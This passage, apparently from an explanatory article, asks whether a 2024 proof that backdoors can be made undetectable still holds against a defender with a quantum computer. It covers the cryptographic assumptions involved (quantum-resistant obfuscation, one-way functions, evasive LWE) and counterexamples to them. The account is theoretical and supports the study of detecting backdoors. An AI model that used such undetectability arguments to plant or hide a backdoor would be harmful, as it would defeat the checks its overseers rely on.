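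For the 2024 backdoor, the relevant case is an ordinary program examined by a defender with a quantum computer. The same proof works against this defender if some iO and some one-way function both resist quantum attacks. Nobody has yet built such an iO from standard assumptions, but Barhoush and colleagues note that nobody has ruled it out. One candidate assumption, evasive LWE, gives an obfuscator for programs that reject every input, but the assumption isn't falsifiable, and *Praxis* cites three papers with counterexamples to it.
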